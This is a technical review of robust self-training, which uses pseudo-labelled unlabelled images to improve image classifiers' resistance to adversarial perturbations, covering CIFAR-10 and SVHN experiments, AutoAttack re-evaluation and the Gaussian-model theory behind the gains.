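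Carmon and colleagues tried the ten-step search with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and their 500,000 unlabelled images. Robust accuracy was 56.5%, barely above the 55.4% of TRADES, which uses no unlabelled images, and well below the 62.5% from adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels. The unlabelled images could add much less than in Uesato and colleagues' experiment because all the labels were available.

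Carmon and colleagues suggest that fixed pseudo-labels did better because an ordinary network produces better labels than a network in robust training. Their ordinary network was 96% accurate, while the network in robust training was 83% accurate and learned from its own predictions.

Entropy minimisation usually improves the ordinary accuracy of virtual adversarial training, but it reduced robustness in Carmon and colleagues' experiments. They varied its weight on a smaller network, which reached 52.1% robust accuracy with robust training on labelled images alone.

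| Weight on entropy | Standard accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.1 | 77.9 | 52.9 |
| 0.6 | 60.0 | 43.4 |
| 3.0 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

### Corrupted images and attacked images

Pseudo-labels can help a great deal when images change for reasons other than an attack. The best-known example is Noisy Student, from *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019). A teacher network trains on the labelled ImageNet photographs and then labels 300 million other images. Xie and colleagues discard images on which a small network has a confidence of 0.3 or less and keep at most 130,000 per class, which leaves 81 million different images.

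A student network at least as large as the teacher then trains on both sets. The teacher labels clean images with its whole network active, but the student has to match those labels while its images are randomly distorted and parts of its network are randomly switched off. The student then becomes the next teacher, and the best model came from three such rounds.

Xie and colleagues tested this model on three sets of difficult images. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that earlier networks tended to get wrong. ImageNet-C adds effects such as blur, snow, fog and sensor noise to ordinary photographs. ImageNet-P alters images gradually and measures how often the network's answer changes, as a percentage of the rate for AlexNet, an early network. The table compares EfficientNet-L2 with and without Noisy Student. Its last row shows accuracy under a ten-step projected gradient attack that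 can change each pixel value by at most 16 levels.

| Test | Labelled images only | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C, accuracy | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-P, flip rate (lower is better) | 23.7 | 12.2 |
| Projected gradient attack, accuracy | 1.1% | 4.4% |

The network gains far more on difficult and corrupted images than the 2.9 points it gains on ordinary ones, but it still fails on more than 95% of images under a ten-step projected gradient attack. A stronger attack might remove the remaining 4.4% accuracy. Xie and colleagues report a gain of 11 points under single-step FGSM with a budget of only 2 pixel steps, and describe the improvement in adversarial robustness as very significant, but the projected gradient results don't support that description. Neither the 11-point gain nor the 4.4% accuracy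 is comparable with the CIFAR-10 results, because these images measure 800 × 800 pixels. An attacker can alter 1.92 million values instead of 3,072, and many tiny changes can add up, as in the toy problem.

A natural corruption such as fog doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it would push an image in the network's most sensitive direction only by coincidence, whereas an attacker calculates that direction. A large collection of unlabelled web photographs includes blurred, dark and badly framed pictures, so it can teach a network about many natural changes, but it won't contain the patterns that an attacker later computes for that network.

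It is less clear how much of the corruption gain comes from the extra images and how much from the noise. The student and the network trained only on labelled images both used RandAugment, a set of random distortions, so the difference between them can't be explained by the brightness and contrast changes that RandAugment shares with ImageNet-C. In a separate test on a smaller network, pseudo-labels raised ordinary accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% with noise on the unlabelled images and to 84.3% without it, which suggests that the noise matters, at least for ordinary accuracy.

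### Later tests of semi-supervised models

Researchers also use "robustness" for a method's tolerance of irrelevant images in the unlabelled pool, as in the *C-Score* experiments that mixed house-number digits into CIFAR-10. In one comparison of four methods, the predictions of all four became more concentrated on a few classes with more digits, most sharply for DS3L, a method designed to give less weight to harmful unlabelled images. These experiments change the training pool but not the test images, so a good result would not show that a classifier can handle foggy or adversarial images.

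Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, tested models that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They compared UniMatchV2, a descendant of FixMatch, with the same type of network trained on the labelled images alone. They measured accuracy as the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect. UniMatchV2 raised the score of the smaller of two networks from 0.661 to 0.758 with 92 labelled images from Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, it raised the score from 0.736 to 0.793 with a thirtieth of the labels, but only from 0.824 to 0.825 with half of them.

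Landgraf and colleagues also tested the models on street scenes with simulated fog and rain, and report that UniMatchV2 may be more robust in these conditions. On ordinary Cityscapes images, however, the network trained on labelled images alone was usually better calibrated and more often uncertain where it was wrong. In one street scene, UniMatchV2 predicted several people, with low uncertainty, in an area that had no true labels, while the other network gave a confused prediction with high uncertainty. A system that refers uncertain predictions to a person would have acted on UniMatchV2's prediction without review.

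## Robust self-training: adversarial training on pseudo-labelled data

Ordinary training on pseudo-labels does not prevent a small change to an image from changing the network's answer. Carmon and colleagues therefore kept the labelling step of self-training but used robust training afterwards, and called the method robust self-training. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published a very similar method, called unsupervised adversarial training, in the same month.

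### The two stages

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, without attacks, on the *n* labelled images.
2. Use this network to give each of the *ñ* unlabelled images a pseudo-label.
3. Train a second network on both sets by minimising a robust loss,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\mathrm{robust}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+w\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n}L_{\mathrm{robust}}(\theta,\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j).$$

Here *x* and *y* are the labelled images and their labels, $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ are the unlabelled images and their pseudo-labels, θ denotes the second network's weights, and *w* controls the influence of the pseudo-labelled images. The main CIFAR-10 experiment used 50,000 labelled images and 500,000 pseudo-labelled ones, with 128 of each in every batch, which amounts to *w* = 0.1. Training ran for 39,000 updates, or about 100 passes through the labelled images and 10 through the pseudo-labelled ones, and took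 28 hours on four graphics processors.

The labelling network gets ordinary training rather than robust training, because it only has to label unaltered images and robust training lowers accuracy on those. With the same design and 50,000 labels, ordinary training gave 96.0% standard accuracy and robust training gave 84.5%. If the web images were as easy as the test images, the ordinary network would mislabel about 20,000 of the 500,000 and the robust one about 77,500.

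An attacker could easily fool the labelling network, but this matters only if the attacker can alter the unlabelled images, which is a form of poisoning. The network labels each image once, before any attacker sees the final classifier, and is not used afterwards.

### The penalty for a changed prediction

For the last step, Carmon and colleagues use the loss from TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that is also their main point of comparison:

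$$L_{\mathrm{robust}}(\theta,x,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D\big[p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's class probabilities, using the same divergence *D* as virtual adversarial training. Training approximates the maximum with ten steps of projected gradient ascent. The weight β = 6 sets the balance between the two terms.

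Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image. The first term of the loss is then 0.105. If the attack lowers the probability to 0.6, the divergence is 0.226 and the total loss, with the divergence weighted by 6, is 1.46. If the attack lowers it to 0.4, which changes the answer, the divergence is 0.551 and the total is 3.41. Most of the loss comes from the divergence in both cases, even though the answer changes only in the second.

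The label appears only in the first term of the loss. A wrong pseudo-label trains the network to predict the wrong class for that image, but the second term still trains it to make consistent predictions on nearby inputs.

### A version with noise, for certified accuracy

Carmon and colleagues also trained networks for randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies. They replaced the worst permitted change in the loss with an average over random noise:

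$$L_{\mathrm{robust}}(\theta,x,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2I)}\,D\big[p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big].$$

The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.25, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. Training requires no attack, so each update takes much less computation, and this version ran for 156,000 updates instead of 39,000.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if the network gives the same class to a share *p* of the noisy copies, with *p* above one half, then no change of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, the result cannot change for lengths below 0.32 if 90% of the copies agree, or below 0.44 if 96% agree.

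The true share is unknown, so the procedure estimates a lower limit from 10,000 copies, with a 0.1% risk of error. Even if every copy agrees, the lower limit is 99.93%, and the longest change the procedure can rule out is about 0.80.

### Fixed targets, online targets, and both

Uesato and colleagues started from the bound that splits robust error into mistakes on unaltered images, which they call the classification loss, and answers that a permitted change can alter, which they call the smoothness loss. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network got 87% of unaltered images right but 46% under attack. Its classification loss is therefore 13%, and its smoothness loss is at least 41%.

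Smoothness is the larger problem, and it can be measured without labels by comparing the network's answers before and after an adversarial change to the input. Uesato and colleagues therefore expected a small labelled set to be enough for classification and used the unlabelled images mainly to improve smoothness. They tried three versions of this approach.

With online targets, the network's current prediction on an unaltered image is the target for the altered one, as in the ten-step version of virtual adversarial training described earlier. Each update normally treats this target as fixed. When Uesato and colleagues let the update change the target too, the network learned to give every class the same probability on the unlabelled images. These predictions are perfectly smooth, but accuracy on new images stayed close to chance, even without an attack.

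With fixed targets, an ordinary network trained on the labelled images assigns a pseudo-label to each unlabelled image before robust training begins. Standard adversarial training then uses these pseudo-labels in place of true labels. With enough unlabelled images, the resulting network should make the same predictions as the labelling network on unaltered images and keep those predictions under small perturbations.

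The third version, UAT++, adds the online loss to the fixed one with a weight of 5. It reuses the altered image from the fixed loss in the online loss to save computation. The table compares these versions with Carmon and colleagues' method.

| Method | Target for an unlabelled image | What the loss penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | Fixed pseudo-label and current prediction | A wrong answer on the unaltered image, plus 6 × the change in prediction |
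| Online targets | Current prediction | The change in prediction |
| Fixed targets | Fixed pseudo-label | A wrong answer on the altered image |
| UAT++ | Fixed pseudo-label and current prediction | A wrong answer on the altered image, plus 5 × the change in prediction |

With many unlabelled images, fixed targets clearly beat online targets on CIFAR-10, and the two did about equally well on SVHN. UAT++ beat both, possibly because the online loss limits overfitting. With fixed targets alone, robust accuracy on the training images reached nearly 100%, while versions with the online loss stayed below 80%.

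### CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images

Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick the 500,000 web images that looked most like the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the attacks have a budget of 8/255. Each robust accuracy is the lowest that the team found or that earlier work had reported on the full test set.

| Network | Extra training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
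|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | None | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Adversarial pre-training | Labelled ImageNet photographs | 87.1 | 57.4 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 89.7 | 62.5 |

Their main attack was a 40-step projected gradient attack that they had tuned against this network. Raising the number of random starts from five to 20 lowered robust accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.3%. The figure for adversarial pre-training is less reliable, because an attack with 1,000 random starts cut it to 52.9% on a tenth of the test images.

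Robust self-training was more accurate than TRADES by 4.8 points on unaltered images and 7.1 points under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is still below the 96.0% that an ordinary network of the same design gets. Bunzel could find an ordinary counterpart of the same or a similar design for 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks, and the robust networks were on average 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered images.

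The TRADES network was slightly larger than Carmon and colleagues' network, so network size does not explain the 7.1-point gain. When they trained their network on the labelled images alone, it reached 54.1% robust accuracy, and only because they stopped training at the best point. Without early stopping, robust accuracy on new images fell towards the end of training while standard accuracy kept rising. This overfitting did not occur with the 500,000 extra images.

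Distorting the labelled images more heavily did not work as well as adding extra images. Robust training with AutoAugment, a set of strong distortions that works very well in ordinary training, reached 47.4% robust accuracy, compared with 47.5% without it. Cutout, which blanks out random squares, reached 51.2%. Both runs overfit, and neither matched TRADES with early stopping.

Uesato and colleagues added images from the same web collection to the full labelled set. With 200,000 extra images and a network the same size as the one used for TRADES, they reached 53.35% robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack, only 0.77 points above TRADES. The larger dataset was hard for a network of that size to fit. A 70-layer network reached 55.04% and a 106-layer one reached 56.30%. They did not report a 106-layer network trained without the extra images, so it's unclear how much of the 3.7-point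 gain over TRADES came from depth.

### Certified gains

Pseudo-labels also improved certified accuracy. Carmon and colleagues compared two noise-trained networks of the same design and found that adding the 500,000 extra images raised certified accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points across a range of perturbation sizes, measured by Euclidean length.

For perturbations of length up to 0.435, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and standard accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. This also certifies the network against every attack that changes each pixel value by at most 2/255, because changing all 3,072 values of an image by that amount produces a perturbation of length √3072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.435. Under this per-pixel limit, the best earlier single network in the comparison had 53.9% certified accuracy and 68.3% standard accuracy. An ensemble of networks reached 63.6% certified accuracy, but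 its standard accuracy was only 64.1%.

Their noise-trained network beat the previous best result under randomized smoothing by about 10 points. Half of that gain came from the unlabelled images, and the rest came from a larger network, different training settings and the stability loss. Compared with training on noisy images, the stability loss alone added 13 points for perturbations of length 0.5, but it lowered standard accuracy by about 3 points.

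These certificates do not cover the usual budget of 8/255. Covering it would require a guarantee up to a length of 1.74, more than twice the longest the procedure can give with these settings. The 62.5% and 63.8% figures describe different networks facing different attackers, so their similarity is a coincidence.

### SVHN: pseudo-labels against true labels

Carmon and colleagues used the extra SVHN images to compare pseudo-labels with true ones. They trained three networks adversarially and three with noise. They attacked the adversarially trained networks with a budget of 4/255, using 100 steps and ten random starts. The table gives the results in percent.

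| Training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Certified accuracy at length 0.435 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7 | 75.3 | 65.0 |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1 | 86.0 | 69.7 |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5 | 86.4 | 70.0 |

The standard accuracies are those of the adversarially trained networks. Pseudo-labels raised accuracy under attack by 10.7 points, 96% of the 11.1-point gain from true labels. They raised certified accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 5.0 for true labels.

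SVHN was an easy test for the pseudo-labels. The labelling network was trained on 73,000 labelled digits, and the extra images are easier than the test images, so only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The perturbation budget was also half the 8/255 usually used on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, adversarial training on SVHN gave weak and inconsistent results, and the attack was still finding new errors after 1,000 steps.

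### How much of the gain from labels?

Uesato and colleagues ran a test with far fewer labels. On CIFAR-10 they kept the labels of 4,000 training images and treated 32,000 others as unlabelled. On SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and used 60,000 unlabelled images. As an upper limit for comparison, they trained a network with the true labels of all these images. They attacked the networks with 20-step FGSM, using a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for SVHN.

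| Training data | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, % | SVHN robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Few labelled images only | 32.5 | 66.0 |
| The same, plus unlabelled images (UAT++) | 54.1 | 84.4 |
| All images with true labels | 55.5 | 86.2 |

The gains of 21.6 and 18.4 points are large, and the remaining gap to true labels is under 2 points on both datasets. Uesato and colleagues state in their abstract that the method captures over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled examples, and in the body of the paper they report 97.6% for CIFAR-10 and 97.9% for SVHN.

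Their own accuracies don't support these percentages. The share of the improvement captured is the gain from unlabelled images divided by the gain from labelled ones:

$$\frac{54.1-32.5}{55.5-32.5}=\frac{21.6}{23.0}\approx 94\%,\qquad \frac{84.4-66.0}{86.2-66.0}=\frac{18.4}{20.2}\approx 91\%.$$

Rounding can't explain the difference, because even the most favourable unrounded values would give 94.3% and 91.6%. The published percentages instead match the ratios of the final accuracies, 54.1/55.5 (about 97.5%) and 84.4/86.2 (97.9%). Such a ratio is high even for a method that adds nothing. By the same calculation, the network trained on only 4,000 labels would achieve 59% of the improvement on CIFAR-10, and the one trained on 1,000 labels would achieve 77% on SVHN.

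The corrected shares still support the main finding that most of the robustness gained from more data comes from the images, not their labels. The share was lower, at 83%, in one of the short extra experiments, which limited the change to each image to a Euclidean length of 0.435. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in that experiment was 47.3% with few labels, 66.3% with unlabelled images added and 70.3% with all the labels.

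### Re-evaluation under AutoAttack

AutoAttack later provided a common test for the published networks. Croce and colleagues explain that it runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed, and that the final score counts only the images for which all four fail. Croce and Hein found that attacks with similar overall success rates often succeed on different images, so the combination succeeds on more images than any single attack.

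On RobustBench, Carmon and colleagues' network has 89.69% standard accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The corresponding figures are 86.46% and 56.03% for the DeepMind group's 106-layer network, and 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES, although the TRADES result is for a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

| Network | Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack | Strongest attack in its own paper | AutoAttack |
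|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 63.1% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Uesato and colleagues, 106 layers | 63.65% | 56.30% | 56.03% |

Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the network of Carmon and colleagues still leads TRADES by 6.5 points and the DeepMind network by 3.0, so the gain from pseudo-labelled data holds. The two networks looked about equal under 20-step attacks, with the DeepMind network slightly ahead, but under AutoAttack the much shallower network of Carmon and colleagues leads by 3.5 points.

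Carmon and colleagues' own attack overestimated their network's robustness by 3 points. Uesato and colleagues had already used MultiTargeted, which came within 0.3 points of AutoAttack. They had also tried a gradient-free attack, in case their network's gradients were misleading. It was weaker than the ordinary gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 64.9% rather than 61.1%.

The AutoAttack results don't show which of the two losses is better, because the groups also used different networks, batch sizes and ways of choosing the extra images, and any of these could account for a few points. RobustBench marks entries that used extra data because, as Croce and colleagues note, such data gives a clear advantage in both standard and robust accuracy. The extra data is often the set that Carmon and colleagues released.

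### Two other methods from 2019

Two other groups had the same idea at about the same time but did not fix the pseudo-labels in advance. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) label each unlabelled image with the class that the network currently predicts during robust training. An attack then looks for a permitted change to the image that moves the network away from this class, and training pushes the network back towards it. The labelled images get ordinary adversarial training, and the unlabelled loss has a weight of at most 0.3. Training had difficulty converging with a weight above 0.5.

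They kept 5,000 or 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels and treated the rest of the 50,000 training images as unlabelled. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under a seven-step projected gradient attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Labels kept | Labelled images only | With the other images unlabelled | All 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30.54 | 33.54 | 49.99 |
| 10,000 | 37.48 | 42.48 | 49.99 |

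The unlabelled images gave 15% and 40% of the gain from true labels, far below the 94% that Uesato and colleagues reached with 4,000 labels. The experiments differ in many details, but poor pseudo-labels are a likely reason for the gap. With 5,000 labels, the network in robust training classified only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly, and it was training on its own predictions.

Zhai and colleagues also tried a one-step attack during training. With 5,000 labels, this raised standard accuracy from 60.57% to 67.14%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.12%. The one-step method that Uesato and colleagues tested kept much of its robustness, probably because they still used a ten-step attack on the labelled images, while Zhai and colleagues used one step on both labelled and unlabelled images.

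Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, do not commit to a single class for an unlabelled image. They run a separate attack for each possible class *y* and record the resulting loss *J*(*y*), which includes a charge for the distance that the attack moves the image. Each class then gets the weight

$$q(y)=\frac{e^{\lambda J(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda J(y')}},$$

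and training uses all the classes in these proportions. A negative λ favours the classes that fit the network's current view, and the user can set how strongly. Suppose three classes have losses of 0.5, 1 and 3. With λ = −1, their weights are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, so the two plausible classes share most of the influence. With λ = −5, the first class gets 0.92. As λ goes to minus infinity, the method gives a single hard pseudo-label, and without the attacks it reduces to Lee's method.

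A positive λ gives more weight to the classes with the largest losses. This protects against trusting a network that may be badly wrong, and the theory of Najafi and colleagues requires a positive λ when the type of network is poorly suited to the data.

The attacker in this theory is also different. Its limit applies to the average distance over the whole dataset, so it can move some images a long way and leave others alone. The method takes a lot of computation, since each unlabelled CIFAR-10 image needs ten attacks. A faster version that considered only the most plausible classes often worked better than the full method.

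On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the method of Najafi and colleagues had lower error under attack than either plain pseudo-labels or the same robust training on labelled images alone. It did better than virtual adversarial training under both attacks tested on SVHN, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the better method depended on the attack. One attack limited the Euclidean length of the change to the image, and the other penalised distance. Because of these attacks, and because Najafi and colleagues added no new images to any dataset, their results are not comparable with the 62.5% of robust self-training.

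## Why unlabelled examples can replace labelled ones: a mathematical model

On the SVHN digits, robust self-training gained almost as much robustness from pseudo-labels as from true labels. A simple model of the data helps to explain why. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar et al. (2018) used this model to prove that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. A year later, Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. proved that, in this model, the additional examples don't need labels.

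### Two clouds of points

The model has two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each input is a list of *d* numbers. Examples of class +1 scatter around a centre μ, and examples of class −1 scatter around the opposite point, −μ:

$$x = y\mu + z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\mu\|^2=d.$$

The scaling gives each coordinate of μ a typical size of 1. The noise σ is much larger, so a single coordinate gives almost no information about the class, and a classifier has to combine weak evidence from many coordinates.

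The learner doesn't know μ. It can estimate the direction by averaging the labelled examples, each multiplied by its label, and then classify a new input by the sign of $\hat\theta^\top x$:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

Multiplying each example by its label gives μ plus noise, whichever class the example came from. Averaging *n* of these products leaves noise with standard deviation σ/√*n* in each coordinate.

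One number determines how well such a classifier does. Call it the margin, *s* = μᵀθ/(σ‖θ‖), the distance of a cloud's centre from the decision boundary in units of the noise. The standard error is *Q*(*s*), the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *s*. An attacker with a budget of ε moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight, as in the earlier toy problem with leftover weights. This lowers the margin by at most ε√*d*/σ, so

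$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{robust}}\le Q\!\left(s-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{\sigma}\right).$$

Carmon and colleagues set σ = (*n*₀*d*)^{1/4}, which makes *n*₀ roughly the number of labelled examples needed for a useful but imperfect classifier. If *d* = 10¹², *n*₀ = 100 and ε = 0.3, then σ is about 3,162. A classifier pointing exactly along μ has a margin of about 316, and an attack can remove at most 95 of it, so near-perfect robustness is possible. With 100 labelled examples, the margin is only about 1, which gives an error of about 16% on unperturbed inputs and is far too small to withstand the attack.

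### Why robustness takes more examples

The averaging rule might just be a poor way to learn, but Schmidt and colleagues proved a limit for every learning method. In the notation of Carmon and colleagues, if

$$n\le n_0\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\ln d},$$

the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/*d*). Always answering with the same class already gives a robust error of ½.

The proof draws each coordinate of μ from a standard normal distribution. From *n* labelled examples, a learner can get at most a best estimate of μ and a known amount of uncertainty around it. The attacker subtracts this estimate from every example of class +1 and adds it to every example of class −1. As far as the learner can tell, both classes now come from the same distribution centred on zero, so it has no rule that can separate them. The attack stays within the budget if no coordinate of the estimate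 exceeds ε in magnitude. In the worked case, with 4,070 examples, a typical coordinate of the estimate is about 0.02 in magnitude, and even the largest of the 10¹² coordinates is almost certainly below 0.3.

The attacker uses one fixed change per class and needs no knowledge of the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues similarly found that an altered image can fool a second network trained on different examples. The limit also applies to the total number of examples, labelled or not, because a method given true labels could ignore them. In this model, unlabelled data can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but can't make a small dataset sufficient.

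Real images show a similar gap. When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer images than accuracy under attack did.

### How the noise cancels when labels are wrong

Self-training in the model has two steps. The average of the *n*₀ labelled examples gives a weak classifier, which assigns a pseudo-label $\tilde y_j$ to each of *ñ* unlabelled examples. The learner then averages again, over the pseudo-labelled examples alone:

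$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{final}}=\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_{j}\tilde y_j\,(y_j\mu+z_j)=\gamma\mu+\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_{j}\tilde y_j z_j,\qquad \gamma=\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_{j}\tilde y_j y_j .$$

Here γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. If a third are wrong, γ is 1/3. Wrong labels shorten the part of the average that points along μ but don't change its direction, and the sign of θᵀ*x* doesn't depend on the length of θ. Carmon and colleagues show that γ is at least 1/6 with high probability, so at least about 58% of the labels are correct. More unlabelled examples then shrink the noise while the signal stays at least that large. With 259 million of them, the noise in each coordinate falls from 3,162 to about 0.2, against a signal of at least 1/6, and the signal outweighs the noise when the 10¹² coordinates are added up.

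This argument has a possible flaw, because the pseudo-labels depend on the noise. The weak classifier is more likely to output +1 when an example's noise points in the classifier's direction, so the noise component along that direction does not average to zero. The pseudo-label depends on the noise only through this component, so in the *d* − 1 perpendicular directions the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and cancels as usual. The error left in the classifier's direction has a length of at most about σ, while the signal γμ is more than 50 times as long.

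### The worked numbers

The theorems hold once *d*/*n*₀ passes certain thresholds, which Carmon and colleagues do not specify. The table gives the results for *d* = 10¹², *n*₀ = 100 and ε = 0.3, assuming that these values pass the thresholds.

| Guarantee | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of at most 1/3, averaging | 100 | 0 |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, averaging | 3.6 million | 0 |
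| Robust error of at most 0.1%, self-training | 100 | 259 million |

The last two rows come from the formulas 4ε²√(*n*₀*d*) and 288ε²√(*n*₀*d*). No method achieves a robust error much below ½ with fewer than about 4,070 examples, so the number of examples proven necessary is far below the number proven sufficient.

The proof requires 72 times as many examples for self-training as for averaging with true labels, but most of this factor comes from cautious steps. Assuming γ = 1/6 accounts for a factor of 36, and a loose bound on the noise doubles it. If the weak classifier gets 16% of the labels wrong, as the margin of 1 implies, γ is about 0.68, and a rough calculation with the same formula gives a factor of about 2.

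The gap appears only when the dimension is very large. With *n*₀ = 100 and ε = 0.3, the lower limit exceeds 100 examples only when *d* passes about 300 million, roughly the number of values in a 100-megapixel colour photograph. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the limit is less than one example. The model therefore shows one way unlabelled data could help, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how many images a real network needs.

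### A single label

Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example can be enough if there is much less noise, with σ at most *d*^{1/4}/32, or about 31 instead of 3,162 for the same *d*. One labelled example then gives a classifier that is more than 99% accurate, and 256ε²√*d* unlabelled examples reduce the robust error to 1% for budgets between ¼*d*^{−1/4} and ¼. At ε = 0.25, that is 16 million unlabelled examples. Zhai and colleagues also proved that one label and enough unlabelled points suffice in this model.

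The result by Carmon and colleagues is stronger evidence than the single-label theorem that self-training tolerates mistakes, because its weak classifier may mislabel a third of the examples, while nearly all the pseudo-labels in the single-label theorem are right from the start.

### Examples that belong to neither class

A collection of unlabelled images usually contains some irrelevant ones. Carmon and colleagues model this by drawing only a share α of the unlabelled examples from the two clouds, while the rest are noise centred on zero. The irrelevant examples add noise to the average but no signal, so the average signal is multiplied by α. The noise in the average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so making up for the weaker signal takes 1/α² times as many unlabelled examples.

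| Relevant share | Unlabelled examples needed | Relevant ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 259 million | 259 million |
| 50% | 1.04 billion | 518 million |
| 10% | 25.9 billion | 2.59 billion |

Carmon and colleagues also proved that, for some choices of μ, self-training by averaging can't avoid this penalty, up to a constant. In this model, adding irrelevant examples therefore does harm, since each one makes the relevant ones less useful. The harm could be greater in practice, because irrelevant photographs, unlike the model's unstructured irrelevant examples, may resemble one class more than another and pull the decision boundary in a consistent direction. It could also be smaller, because a real learner can filter its data before using them.

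### Where the model stops resembling images

The classes in the model are extremely well separated. In the worked case, the best classifier has a standard error of at most *e*^{−50,000} and a robust error of at most *e*^{−12,500}. By contrast, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer have a reliably correct label. The cluster assumption also holds perfectly in the model, because each class is a single round cloud and a straight boundary separates the two.

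Confirmation bias can also hardly develop in this model, because the weak classifier's mistakes distort the final average in only one of 10¹² directions and the learner labels the data only once. A deep network's mistakes are more systematic. The images it mislabels often share visual features, so adding more of them doesn't cancel the error.

How many more examples robust learning needs than standard learning depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class centre slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, and a single labelled example is then enough for a robust classifier. The pixels of MNIST digits are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding layer greatly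 reduced the number of MNIST images a network needed to be robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which is one reason to think that colour photographs behave more like the Gaussian model in this respect.

### Theory beyond two Gaussian clouds

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, made the model more flexible by passing the Gaussian points through a non-linear function, as some image generators do, and letting the classifier compute non-linear features before it applies a linear rule. The gap remains, but a constant number of labels and about ε²√*d* log *d* unlabelled examples close it, even if the unlabelled data come from a somewhat different source. The centres of the two unlabelled clouds may differ from the true ones by a fixed fraction of the distance between them, at most a quarter.

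*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gaussian model to justify consistency training, which trains a network to give matching predictions on different versions of an image. It proves that about √*d* unlabelled points close the gap. In practice, methods of this kind usually replace the unlabelled points with distorted copies of the labelled images. The theorem doesn't cover that substitution, because it relies on noise cancelling out across independently drawn points, and a distorted copy carries much of the same noise as the original.

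*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) drops assumptions about the shape of the data. It studies how many examples a learner needs to perform nearly as well as the best classifier in a given set, whatever the distribution. Its method follows the same pattern as robust self-training.

Suppose first that some classifier in the set makes no robust errors. The number of labels the semi-supervised method needs then depends on how many inputs the set can label in every possible combination while keeping each label constant under all permitted changes. This number can be far smaller than the one that determines how many labels supervised robust learning needs. For any *n*, there are sets of classifiers for which a supervised method needs at least on the order of *n* labels, while the semi-supervised method needs a constant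 number of labels and about *n* unlabelled examples. The total amount of data stays about the same, as in the Gaussian model. Ordinary learning without an attacker has no such gap.

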